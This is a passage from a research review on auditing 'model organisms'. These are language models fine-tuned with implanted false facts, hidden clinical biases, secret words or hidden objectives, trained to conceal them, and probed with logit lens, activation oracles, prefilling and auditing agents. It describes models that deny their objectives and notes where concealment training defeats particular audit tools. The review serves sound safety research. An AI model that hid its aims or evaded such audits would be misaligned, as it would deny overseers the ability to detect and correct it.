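All the scores so far were computed by subtracting a reference model's activations, and most of the signal disappears without this step. In the unmixed transcript model, the probability on submarine-related words drops from 68.7% to about 0.001%. Without a reference, the logit lens shows essentially nothing in the last layer of any OLMo cake model. In the ADL study, baking words were readable without subtraction in a fully fine-tuned Gemma model, but that model had trained on 40,000 documents.

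The choice of reference model also matters. By default, the team used the checkpoint from before preference training, so the difference includes the effects of both ordinary preference training and the quirk. It also tried a "sibling", a model that had gone through normal preference training without the quirk. Activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with either reference, but the logit lens results differed widely between the two.

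### Why mixing gave a different result

Minder and colleagues found that mixing in even a little web text greatly weakened the trace, while Szablewski and colleagues found no reliable effect at a 1:1 ratio. In eight comparisons between mixed and unmixed OLMo models using activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered the score in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. Its effect on the students was just as inconsistent. On average, mixing lowered scores by 17.4 points for students of transcript-trained teachers, raised them by 9.8 points for students of SDF teachers, and hardly changed them for the rest.

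Minder and colleagues added web text to the same 40,000 documents, which shows what web text does to a given training set. Szablewski and colleagues instead held the behaviour constant, which shows whether a builder who needs a certain QER gets a less readable model by mixing. Holding the behaviour constant can require more training on the quirk itself. The mixed DPO cake model on OLMo saw about 6,750 quirk pairs, two and a half times as many as the unmixed one, and the extra training may have restored some of the trace that mixing removed.

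Weaker learning explains only part of the drop in the trace. When Minder and colleagues diluted the training data, belief in the implanted facts fell much less than the trace did in two of the three models. Weaker learning could explain more of the drop in Llama, where belief fell noticeably.

The OLMo cake models trained with SDF offer the closest comparison because they use the same false facts, type of document and source of web text as the earlier experiment. The mixed model was trained on fewer cake documents than the unmixed one (720 against 960) and reached nearly the same QER. Mixing lowered the logit lens score at the last layer only from 2.4% to 2.1%, though it cut the score at the layer before by more than half. Neither the kind of quirk nor the choice of unrelated data can explain why the highest score barely changed. But these scores are low and come from a single pair of models.

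Several differences remain even in this pair. The unmixed model trained on about a fortieth as many documents as the earlier cake models, so it may have developed less of the constant push towards baking that mixing is supposed to prevent. The two sides of the comparison also use different base models and different reference models.

The text used for the measurement also matters. ADL looks for the trace at the start of web texts, and the researchers had mixed web text into the training data, so training had penalised the trace on the same kind of text they later tested. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed web text into their SDF data, but measured the trace on chats. Both results make sense if mixing removes the trace mainly from text that resembles the added data. The submarine models fit this explanation, because their added data and test texts were both conversations, and mixing cut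 the last-layer score by half for DPO and by three quarters for transcripts. The ItalianFood DPO models don't fit, since the mixed one had the higher score, but their learning rates differed by a factor of ten.

The reading method probably matters too. An activation oracle receives differences from individual prompts, so it could detect text-dependent changes that ADL's averaging hides. The usable logit lens readings leaned moderately towards mixed models being harder to read, which is closer to the earlier finding. However, many of the logit lens comparisons fell below the noise floor, and there was too little steering data to draw a conclusion.

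The noise floor was at most a few percent, too small to explain the activation oracle results, but variation between individual models might explain them. Two large decreases, two large increases and four cases of little change are roughly what one would expect if mixing had no consistent effect and each model's readability depended partly on chance differences in training. The team's confidence intervals can't rule this out, because they are calculated as if verdicts on the same 20 prompts were independent, and each interval covers only one trained model.

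An experiment would need to change one thing at a time to separate these explanations. Researchers could implant the cake facts in one base model with 1,000 and with 40,000 documents, each with and without an equal amount of web text, and train several copies of each version. They could then adjust the training so that the mixed and unmixed copies match on both QER and FFA, and apply Patchscope and activation oracles to every copy, on both web text and chats.

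## Checking a model organism for damage from training

Two cake models can give the false baking tips equally often but otherwise behave very differently. *How to Train Your Model Organism*, by Wang, Bau and Wallace, shows such a pair from the Lottery suite, whose models Szablewski's team had matched on behaviour. When asked an ordinary question, one model answers normally and the other repeats itself. A builder who measured only the quirk expression rate would miss this difference.

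Damage from training can hide what a model has learned. An auditor will learn little by questioning a model that can barely hold a conversation, and a white-box method may fail if training has distorted the model's internals. Narrow training can make learned content harder to recover as well as easier, sometimes in the same model.

### Five checks

Wang, Bau and Wallace compare each model organism with its reference model in five ways:

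- **Behaviour with and without the trigger.** Suppose a model should recommend aggressive treatment to young patients. One rate, r, is how often it does so when the patient is young. The other, r_c, is how often it does so in matching cases where the patient isn't. If both are high, the model has learned to recommend aggressive treatment to everyone.
- **General knowledge.** This is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A specialised model also takes an exam in its own field.
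- **Chat quality.** A language model grades answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench.
- **Naturalness of written reasoning.** Both models solve school maths problems, and the researchers keep only problems that both get right. After seeing a few labelled examples, a judge guesses which model wrote each of 100 further solutions.
- **Naturalness of activations.** This check uses the share of relevant tokens in ADL's Patchscope readout.

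The researchers then convert everything except the behaviour rates to a scale on which 1 means "indistinguishable from the reference model":

knowledge or chat score = min(organism's result / reference model's result, 1)

reasoning score = min(2 · (1 − a), 1), where a is the judge's accuracy

activation score = 1 − t, where t is the share of relevant tokens

A high activation score therefore means a weak trace, the reverse of token relevance in the ADL study. In one cake model trained on synthetic documents, 22.5% of the tokens were relevant, which gives an activation score of 0.775. Despite this fairly high score, the tokens included "Cooking", "Ingredient" and "recipe", which point to the topic of the training documents.

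The same drop in score can mean very different things on different scales. A reasoning score of 0.75 means that the judge was right 62.5% of the time, so the model's style has shifted a little. An activation score of 0.75 means that a quarter of the tokens reveal the subject. The average also weights all the scores equally, so a builder worried about salience shouldn't rely on it.

### Retraining models that follow hidden rules

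The clearest case of damage that may obscure what a model learned comes from models with hidden decision rules. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car described by ten attributes. Each model follows its own decision tree, one to four levels deep. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give only the answer.

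An investigating agent sees ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one white-box tool, and predicts the model's other decisions. For models without explanations, the agent was right 75.0% of the time with no tool and 74.6% with the logit lens. The best tool, relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, raised accuracy to 79.7%. The logit lens did not seem to help, but damage from training might be part of the reason.

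Wang, Bau and Wallace took 80 of the answer-only models, all with car-buying rules, and used DPO to train new models on the same rules. Every new model had to follow its rule at least 95% of the time, the same standard Zhong's team used. The table shows each score as a percentage of the maximum. It also includes versions that Zhong's team trained on one part unrelated data to four parts task data, but those figures come from only three models of each kind.

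| Score | Original | Retrained with DPO | Original recipe plus chat data | Original recipe plus web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 97% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Chat quality | 86% | 94% | 79% | 63% |
| Written reasoning | 47% | 88% | 3% | 5% |
| Activations | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage. The activation scores are also near their ceiling, so these models have almost no trace of the kind ADL detects. Yet the judge could easily recognise the original models' reasoning.

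The researchers then tested whether repairing a model made its rule easier to recover. For each of nine methods, including two baselines that use no tool output, they compared the change in the agent's accuracy with the changes in the four scores. For the logit lens, the score changes explained 25% of the variation in accuracy changes beyond what tree depth explained. Accuracy improved most for models whose knowledge and chat quality improved most. Circuit tracing, which maps how internal features lead to the answer, showed a weaker relationship that depended on individual models. No other method showed a reliable relationship.

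In one model, the rule depended mainly on the car's brand, and the model usually rejected BMWs. Across six rejected BMWs, "BMW" appeared among a layer's ten strongest logit lens tokens 13 times in the original model and 64 times in the retrained one. With the original readout, the agent usually concluded that only price mattered, and was typically right 56% of the time. With the new readout, it usually found both brand and price, and was right about 75% of the time. This case study covers only one model, so it illustrates a possible mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

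Analyzing the original models without accounting for how simple their rules were would have been misleading. Some three-level trees give the same answer on both branches of most splits, so a single attribute decides everything. Such rules are easy to guess, and teaching them does less damage to the model. As a result, models with better general knowledge and chat quality had rules that were easier to recover, even for the agent that saw only ten decisions and no tool output. Damage to the model couldn't have affected that agent, because the decisions it saw followed the rule either way. The correlations disappeared after controlling for how well a single attribute could predict the decisions.

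A complicated rule does more damage, so there is more to repair, and it also leaves more room for the agent's accuracy to improve. Comparing two models with the same rule avoids most of this problem, though perhaps not all.

### Lottery models are easier to read when less damaged, but only without a reference

The same researchers ran their checks on 19 of the Lottery models based on OLMo 2 1B. After they adjusted for differences between the three quirks, general knowledge scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the probability the logit lens gave to words about the quirk. The correlations were 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for written reasoning. Models that did better on these checks therefore tended to show more signs of the quirk, although one might expect a model closer to its reference to show fewer.

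The result applies only when the logit lens is applied to the model's own activations. When it is applied to activation differences, the correlation with general knowledge falls to 0.16, and activation oracles show no clear relationship either way. The ranking of the submarine models also depends on whether a reference model is used. With one, the unmixed transcript model had by far the strongest logit lens reading and the integrated model the weakest. Without one, the integrated model's reading was the strongest, at more than five times the transcript model's.

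These readings are very small, however. The integrated submarine model assigned 0.087% of its probability to words that the judge marked as relevant, and the transcript models assigned 0.016%. The words included "defenders", "rail" and "Buccane", presumably a piece of "buccaneer". A healthy OLMo model without the submarine training might also produce some of these words, and its reading would be the natural baseline.

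The training recipe could also account for the correlation. A randomly chosen DPO model had a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen supervised one on general knowledge, and a 96% chance of having the higher logit lens reading. Perhaps DPO preserves knowledge and separately leaves the quirk easier to read. Nineteen models are too few to separate the two explanations. A direct test would be to damage one organism through unrelated training, keep its quirk at the same rate, and check whether the readings fall.

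### Models with clinical biases

To test this on something closer to a real failure, Wang, Bau and Wallace trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show biases when answering medical questions. Some models favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, others favour aggressive treatment for young patients, and others favour low doses for Asian patients. The training examples contained only the chosen answer, so any reasoning the models write comes from abilities they already had.

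The training set for each bias had 1,500 cases with the trigger and 500 without it, in which the model learned to give the ordinary answer. For the age and race biases, a model passed if it chose the biased answer in at least 60% of cases with the trigger and at most 30% without it. For the gender bias, the limits were 75% and 5%. Only 163 of 603 candidates passed. Each test set had 50 questions, so one question changed a rate by two percentage points, and some models near the limits will have passed or failed by luck.

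Among the models that passed, DPO preserved medical knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning did, by 10 to 17 points on the normalised scale. Supervised fine-tuning didn't close the gap when given a penalty similar to DPO's built-in comparison with the reference model, although that comparison had seemed a likely reason for the difference. The DPO recipe also included an extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Without that term, the average rate of biased answers fell from 63% to 17% for age and from 65% to 17% for race, and many responses contained no readable answer.

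An auditing agent then tried to discover each bias by questioning the model, with or without white-box tools. Whether the bias was easier to read in less damaged models depended on the bias. Among the race models, those with better medical knowledge produced more bias-related words under the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49). Among the gender and age models, those with better chat quality produced fewer (correlations of −0.40 and −0.49, respectively).

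The models' written reasoning was a better guide to whether questioning alone would reveal the bias. When race models gave a biased answer, their reasoning openly used the patient's ethnicity 79% of the time on average. The figure was 44% for gender and 9% for age, and the agent was likewise most successful on race models, then gender, then age. Across all 163 models, the correlation between this rate and the agent's grade was 0.79. Training that changes how a model writes out its reasoning may therefore change the score of any method that relies on conversation.

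### Merging back towards the reference model

A builder can undo some of the damage after training by averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

W_merged = (1 − q) · W_reference + q · W_trained

At q = 1 the merged model is the trained model, and at q = 0 it is the reference model. If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, the merged weight at q = 0.8 is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58. With LoRA, the trained weights are W + BA, so merging gives W + q · BA. The builder only has to multiply the adapter's update BA by q, which requires no further training.

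Merging helps if the damage shrinks faster than the behaviour does. In one model with the age bias, the biased answer appeared in 72% of cases with the trigger before merging. The rate was 74% or 76% down to q = 0.8, a difference of one or two questions, and fell below the 60% threshold at q = 0.6 and lower. Over the full range of q, the medical knowledge score rose from 0.82 to 0.97 and the reasoning score from 0.91 to 1. The behaviour probably survives a small reduction in q because the model still gives the biased answer as long as it ranks above the others, even by a smaller margin.

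The right value of q varies. In the race and gender models examined, the behaviour barely weakened as q fell to 0.6. Merged models had the best average score for each of the three biases, though for race and gender they beat unmerged DPO models by less than 0.01.

Merging is unlikely to fix a cake model that is too easy to read. Reducing every weight change by a fifth should shrink the constant shift in activations towards baking by roughly a fifth without changing its direction much. ADL rescales the average difference before decoding it, so the smaller size should matter little. In the clinical models, merging left the activation score almost unchanged, but that score was already nearly perfect. Nobody has yet reported testing merging on a model with a strong trace.

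### When to mix in unrelated data

Minder and colleagues advise people building model organisms to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the implanted fact, while Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data without a specific reason. The two recommendations are based on very different models.

The clinical models had no trace for mixing to remove, since their average activation scores without it were at least 0.989 for every recipe and bias. In each of the six comparisons (three biases, each with supervised fine-tuning and DPO), mixing in an equal amount of chat data lowered the naturalness score of their written reasoning, by 0.028 to 0.157. In the worst case, the judge's accuracy rose from about 53% to 61%.

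The style of the chat data caused the unnatural reasoning. One dataset, Dolci, is full of lists. After DPO with Dolci mixed in, 11.1% of the models' maths solutions used bullet-point lists, compared with 1.5% of the reference model's. Another dataset, UltraFeedback, made the solutions terse, with about half as many lines as before. Models trained on Dolci alone, with no medical data, had similarly unnatural reasoning.

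With DPO, however, mixing raised the medical knowledge score for all three biases, and the overall average fell by less than 0.01 in each case. The case against mixing is therefore much weaker for benchmarks that depend only on the models' knowledge than for those that depend on what the models write.

The Lottery models are more informative for someone implanting facts, because some of them had a trace. This table compares the unmixed versions with the mixed ones, which had web text added for SDF and chat data for the other recipes. The reference model's MT-Bench grade was 5.34 out of 10.

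| Quirk and recipe | Relevant tokens, unmixed → mixed | MT-Bench grade, unmixed → mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cake, SDF | 22.5% → 25.2% | 5.24 → 5.15 |
| Cake, transcripts | 0% → 0% | 5.14 → 3.85 |
| Cake, DPO | 0.1% → 0% | 5.30 → 5.01 |
| Italian food, SDF | 4.6% → 0.3% | 4.84 → 3.67 |
| Italian food, transcripts | 0.2% → 0% | 4.56 → 3.79 |
| Italian food, DPO | 5.5% → 0% | 5.19 → 4.60 |
| Submarines, transcripts | 3.1% → 0.2% | 4.57 → 4.15 |
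| Submarines, DPO | 0% → 0% | 5.24 → 5.41 |

Mixing nearly eliminated three modest traces but left the only strong one, in the cake model, intact. That model had trained on web text and ADL measured its trace on web text, so the result casts doubt on the idea that mixing removes the trace mainly from text like the added data. The trace may have survived because of how Szablewski's team matched behaviour, or because these models saw so few cake documents. Each row compares single models, so the result could also be due to chance.

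Chat quality fell in seven of the eight rows, but the margin of error on each grade is about half a point, so only the larger drops are meaningful. Some of the loss may come from poor data. Szablewski and colleagues discovered after their experiments that their chat dataset contained many duplicates, so the models probably saw the same conversations repeatedly. The duplicates can't explain the drop in the Italian food model trained with SDF, because its training data was mixed with web text instead of chats.

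Minder's advice is best supported for models that learned from tens of thousands of synthetic documents and have a strong trace, while the advice against mixing is best supported for those that learned short answers and have no visible trace. A builder can tell which case applies by running ADL on an unmixed model first. If mixing is necessary, unrelated answers written by the reference model itself may do less harm than chat data from another source. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) offers indirect support for this. Qwen3.5 4B kept more of its accuracy on a difficult science exam when trained on text it had rewritten itself than when trained on GPT-4.1's rewrites, but its own rewrites instilled the intended traits less strongly.

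### Damage that the checks can miss

A model can do well on common tests and still behave strangely. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal study by Tan and colleagues, tested three released collections of model organisms. Most of the models kept their general knowledge but often became worse at following precise instructions and less consistent in their preferences. None stayed close to its reference model on every test.

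Some models also revealed their training data. The AuditBench collection includes versions of Qwen3 14B trained on synthetic documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. These models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 responses. The researchers examined 300 of those responses and judged 41% to be complete non sequiturs. About half of these non sequiturs also described the model's hidden quirk as if it were a documented fact. An auditor could therefore discover such a model's quirk by accident, regardless of any other damage to the model.

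Several readers disputed how serious the damage was. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explained why one of them often failed to use its reasoning format properly. The main AuditBench results came from Llama models. Another reader said that a model trained to be poetic will naturally be worse at following precise instructions, and thought the real problem for auditing tests was that the quirks were too salient.

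Tan's team and Wang, Bau and Wallace warn that builders could overfit to checks like these. If a builder added the reference model's own maths solutions to the training data, the reasoning score would probably rise towards 1, because the judge is given only maths solutions, but the model might still write oddly about medicine or cakes. It would be safer to choose the training recipe using some of the checks and keep others, such as instruction following and reasoning on a different subject, for one final test.

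## What elicitation scores on implanted facts can and cannot show

Even with healthy, carefully matched models, a benchmark gives only a score, and readers have to decide what follows from it. Suppose one white-box method names the false oven temperature in 80 of 100 cake models, a second does so in 50 and a third in none. A reader might draw four conclusions:

- The best method can get a fact out of a model that doesn't volunteer it.
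- It would also recover about 80% of similar facts that models learned in ordinary training.
- It is better than the method that scored 50.
- The method that scored zero would fail on ordinary knowledge too, since it failed on facts that were unusually easy to find.

Showing that a method can work at all takes the least evidence. A few successes are enough if the auditor couldn't have guessed the fact and the method doesn't produce it from a model that lacks it. High salience doesn't weaken this conclusion, because the method still got the fact from the model.

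The 80% result may not apply to ordinary knowledge, because implanted facts are often more salient. White-box scores are an especially doubtful guide to such knowledge, since activation oracle scores varied widely even among Lottery models that showed their quirks about equally often.

Making implanted facts less salient can lower the scores of two elicitation methods without changing their ranking, as long as one score doesn't fall much more than the other. Researchers can test this by training the same facts into models in several ways. If one method scores higher both on the models where the facts are easiest to elicit and on those where they are hardest, it is probably the better method.

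### Why failing on an easy fact may not mean failing on a hard one

The argument from failure is attractive because it would make even an overly easy benchmark useful for discarding bad methods. Write r(s) for the chance that a method recovers a fact with salience s, when everything else stays the same. If implanted facts are at least as salient as ordinary ones, and r never falls as s rises, then

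r(s_ordinary) ≤ r(s_implanted)

A method that scores zero on implanted facts would also score zero on ordinary ones, provided that neither the salience of implanted facts nor anything else about them ever makes them harder to elicit.

Training a model to conceal a fact can break the second requirement. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. Prefilling worked more than 90% of the time on two of the three kinds of model, but only 4% to 7% of the time on the third, the Taboo models, in the paper's revised version. The researchers attribute the low rate to training that strongly suppressed the secret English word. Asking for the word in another language worked notably better. An auditor who tested prefilling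 only on Taboo models would have rejected one of the best methods in the study.

Damage from training can have a similar effect, and may have done so in the models with hidden car-buying rules. Fragility can also make a fact harder to elicit, although it makes the fact easier to elicit when the concealment is what's fragile. Password-locked models hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In a toy comparison, the results were more fragile with fine-tuning than with training from scratch. One researcher who had worked on these models guessed that restoring the ability would take two to ten times as many examples as the original experiments had indicated.

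It's less clear whether salience itself ever makes a fact harder to find. It could if a readout lists only 20 words and "cake", "oven" and "flour" take places that "450" would otherwise have filled. ADL's agents did find the subject much more often than the claim, but that alone doesn't show that words about the subject displaced the claim.

An elicitation method's failure is therefore most informative when the model states the fact if asked directly, has had no concealment training, and does well on the damage checks. Even then, it's only moderate evidence that the method would fail on ordinary knowledge.

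### Taboo models

The Taboo models come from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which used a memory-saving form of LoRA to train 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word. The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but never the secret word, so each model had to infer it.

The researchers gave each model ten prompts. For the white-box methods, they looked at layer 32 while the model was writing its answers and excluded any word the model had written.

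| Method | Models with at least one success in ten attempts | Accuracy over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Prefilling at the start | 15% | 2% |
| Prefilling after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess per answer | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per answer | 35% | 12% |
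| Logit lens, five guesses per answer | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per answer | 55% | 35% |

These results show that the logit lens can find a word that a model is hiding. They give much weaker support for ranking the logit lens above black-box methods. It beat the direct questions, but its 75% score allowed five guesses per answer, while prefilling in mid-game reached 70% with one guess. A model that read the hints did best. The researchers give that result little weight because a model with a hidden objective wouldn't give hints about it. That is a fair reason, but the result also shows how easy this secret is to find.

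Excess salience may not explain much of the white-box scores. The researchers read the models' activations while the models were giving hints, and a model can hardly describe a smile without representing it. Narrow training had the unusual effect of making the models play this hinting game in nearly every conversation. An auditor looking for ordinary knowledge would first have to find a conversation where it was relevant.

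### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge*, the team kept the Taboo game and added two other kinds of model, all trained with LoRA:

- **Taboo** models, based on Gemma 2 9B, learned from 300 game conversations and 150 examples of refusing to reveal the word. The words were "gold", "moon" and "cloud".
- **User Gender** models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, learned from 500 conversations whose answers suited either a man or a woman. Another 225 examples mostly taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender.
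- **Secret Side Constraint** models, based on Llama 3.3 70B, learned from about 43,000 examples to obey an instruction written in Base64, a simple way of encoding text. Another 5,000 examples taught them not to reveal it.

Cywiński and colleagues are a rare example of a team correcting its own benchmark because implanted facts were too easy to elicit. The first version of their paper describes no unrelated data in the training. For the revised version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, noting that white-box methods had been unrealistically effective on the unmixed Taboo models.

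A small language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had one guess at the word or the gender, or five at the encoded instruction. Random guesses would get the gender right half the time, so a 60% score on that task would be much weaker evidence of successful elicitation than a 60% score on the Taboo word. In the first version, white-box methods did best on Taboo. Prefilling did best on the other two tasks, along with a related method that has the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply.

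The team also ran the white-box methods on the original models, before training any secret into them. The output did not help the auditor identify the Taboo word or the user's gender, and was sometimes misleading. It helped slightly with the encoded instructions, because the original Llama can already decode some Base64. This control supports the conclusion that the methods can extract a secret added by training.

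A constant trace is an unlikely explanation for the results on encoded instructions, because the secret changed with every prompt. The trace might represent Base64 or following instructions, but it couldn't contain a particular secret such as "reply as if you were furious". A constant trace is a more likely explanation for the User Gender models' results. Every training conversation for a given model assumed the same gender, so a constant push towards "woman" or "man" would have helped with nearly all of them.

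White-box methods did worse when the auditor asked for the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without activating its internal representation of the secret, so the relevant activity appears in only some answers. If so, white-box scores depend on how active that representation is, and a recovery rate measured on an unusually salient fact may not carry over to less salient ones.

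### The auditing game with a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025). Its model tries to please reward models by exploiting their supposed biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the original training in three stages:

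1. The model trained on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes.
2. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught it to exploit the biases.
3. Further training taught it to deny having this objective.

Three of four human teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. Access to training data can also make an implanted fact too easy to find, because thousands of documents describe the biases outright and a search can turn them up quickly. An ordinary fact may occur in a handful of documents among billions, in words that nobody would think to search for.

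AI agents later played the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools solved it 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. The interpretability and data-search tools were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so this combined approach may succeed less often even on other implanted objectives.

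In the replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the same documents but used DPO for both later stages. They tried to get around the concealment in two ways, by having the model write the user's next message and by having it continue a third-person text about "the assistant". Marks's team had obtained information about the biases in 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second. In the Llama model, both methods worked before concealment training but almost never afterwards, so models trained on the same documents differed in how easily this information could be elicited.

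The white-box evidence also depends on which sparse autoencoder is used. Marks's team used one trained on the synthetic documents, so it could have learned features specific to the implanted subject. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard one and still found a feature that was active both when the Llama model exploited a bias and when it processed the documents. But in the original Llama, that feature mainly responds to scientific and technical text, including chemistry. They didn't run an auditing game and don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

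### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They varied the training by combining two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it, which produced four models per behaviour and 56 in all.

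The team taught a behaviour with either 40,000 synthetic documents in which the fictional PRISM-4 has the behaviour, or 3,000 conversations showing the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 general ones. To teach concealment, the team used either supervised fine-tuning or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The bad examples were confessions, so KTO directly penalised confessing.

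An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with supervised concealment and in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
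| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

How much a tool helps depends on how the model was trained, which these averages don't show. On document-trained models with supervised concealment, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment, they made little difference, with success around 34% either way. With KTO, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. Readers of a benchmark with only the easiest models would have concluded that white-box tools help.

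The difference between documents and conversations can't be attributed entirely to salience. Half of the conversation data was unrelated to the behaviour, while the paper mentions no unrelated text among the documents. There were also far more documents, and they stated the behaviour explicitly, while the conversations only showed it. A model that has read "PRISM-4 favours Russia" thousands of times can answer the auditor by repeating that statement.

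AuditBench also provides direct evidence that a low score can reflect how an agent uses a tool. Plain text completion did not raise the overall score, but agents never tried it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When a helper wrote the prompts, the technique succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with supervised concealment.

Useful evidence can even make an agent do worse. Petri's summaries raised detection of models that defer to mistaken users from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and detection of a strong concern for animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and although the summaries described this plainly, the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

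### Where researchers have measured a trace

For most narrowly trained models, nobody has published a measurement of whether they carry the kind of trace that ADL finds, though readers often assume that they all do.

| Models | Unrelated training data | Do the white-box methods subtract a reference? | Readable trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo, May 2025 | None described | No | Yes, in Taboo models based on the same Gemma model |
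| Three kinds of secret | None in the first version, ten times as much chat in the revision | No, the original model is only a control | Suspected in the User Gender models |
| Auditing game | None described for the documents | Not in the methods described here | Suspected in the original; found by Diff Mining in a Llama model of the same description |
| AuditBench | Equal amount of general chat for conversations, none described for documents | No | Suspected |

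Sheshadri and colleagues compared three AuditBench models with the original Llama, using methods that included ADL's. They looked for side effects and found some, such as invented facts about PRISM-4's size, but didn't report how readable the hidden behaviours were.

The third column matters because, in most of the Lottery models, much of the readable signal disappeared without a reference model. If the same is true here, the trace probably raised these white-box scores less than the ADL results suggest. The trace can raise scores more for methods that subtract a reference model, and on any future benchmark that gives auditors one.

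Without a reference model for comparison, one AuditBench case still looks like high salience. The models were trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, with supervised training to conceal it. Ordinary chat revealed the behaviour in 1 run of 16, compared with 8 using a sparse autoencoder and 14 using an activation oracle. The autoencoder showed features about AI governance on general prompts that didn't mention regulation, but these prompts asked the model about itself and its goals, which might activate such features in any chatbot. Running the same prompts through the original Llama would show how much of the activation came from the training.

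### Black-box scores are exposed too

Narrow training can help even methods that have no access to activations. In a blog post on AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before concealment training, the document-trained models confessed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. In the auditing game, Marks's team put a tag in front of the synthetic documents because the model might otherwise reveal its objective when given an empty prompt, which would have let an auditor find it just by sampling text.

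The 86.6% for text completion probably has a similar cause. Training on the documents taught the model to continue plain text about PRISM-4, and text completion also has the model continue plain text. The technique might work on ordinary knowledge too, since that also comes from documents. But after training on 40,000 documents about one subject, the model may bring it up with little prompting, while an ordinary fact is only one of the many things the model could produce.

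Conversation-trained models can also leak in this way. One AuditBench behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. The training had targeted only the assistant's side of the conversations, but its subject had spread to the user's side as well.

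Narrow fine-tuning is less likely to inflate elicitation scores when the model is asked a specific question, but black-box methods that let the model choose what to write about need the same caution as white-box methods.

### When narrow training is the right test

Some of the researchers who first warned about narrow fine-tuning also gave reasons not to dismiss experiments that use it. One reason is that a good theory can justify extrapolating from those experiments. For example, theory suggests that subliminal learning should occur in any kind of training under certain conditions. Elicitation has no comparable theory, which would have to explain why prefilling or the logit lens works and predict how well it would work on a fact that the model learned among billions of others.

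Another reason is that some deployed models are narrowly tuned. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune its models on their own data and use the results. A provider checking such a model can compare it with the original to find out what the customer's data changed. High scores on unmixed implanted facts are directly relevant to this task, but they may not carry over, since the model tuned on food pictures for practical use had only a faint trace of its tuning.

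Dangerous traits might also be salient in their own right. A model that secretly works against its developers might keep that aim active during unrelated tasks, and its scheming might be fragile. Some model organisms should therefore have these properties. But nobody knows how salient such an aim would be, so a benchmark needs models at several levels of salience.

One reader of the original warning objected that every training technique except pretraining on web text is narrow, and that odd salience and fragility already appear in the leading models. The objection is reasonable for individual stages of training, such as a long run of reinforcement learning on programming. It's less convincing for post-training as a whole, because ADL revealed little after chat training and the integrated DPO models were hard to interpret. The variety of the data seems to matter more than whether the training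 comes after pretraining.

### Reading an invented benchmark

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose a builder uses each of three recipes to implant false facts in 40 models, and matches the recipes so that the models state the facts equally often and hold them equally firmly. The builder doesn't train any of the models to conceal the facts. An auditor gets one attempt per model to name the false claim. The last column shows how often the auditor names one of the claims when auditing 40 models with no implanted fact.

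| Method (invented results) | Unmixed | Mixed 1:1 | Distilled | No implanted fact |
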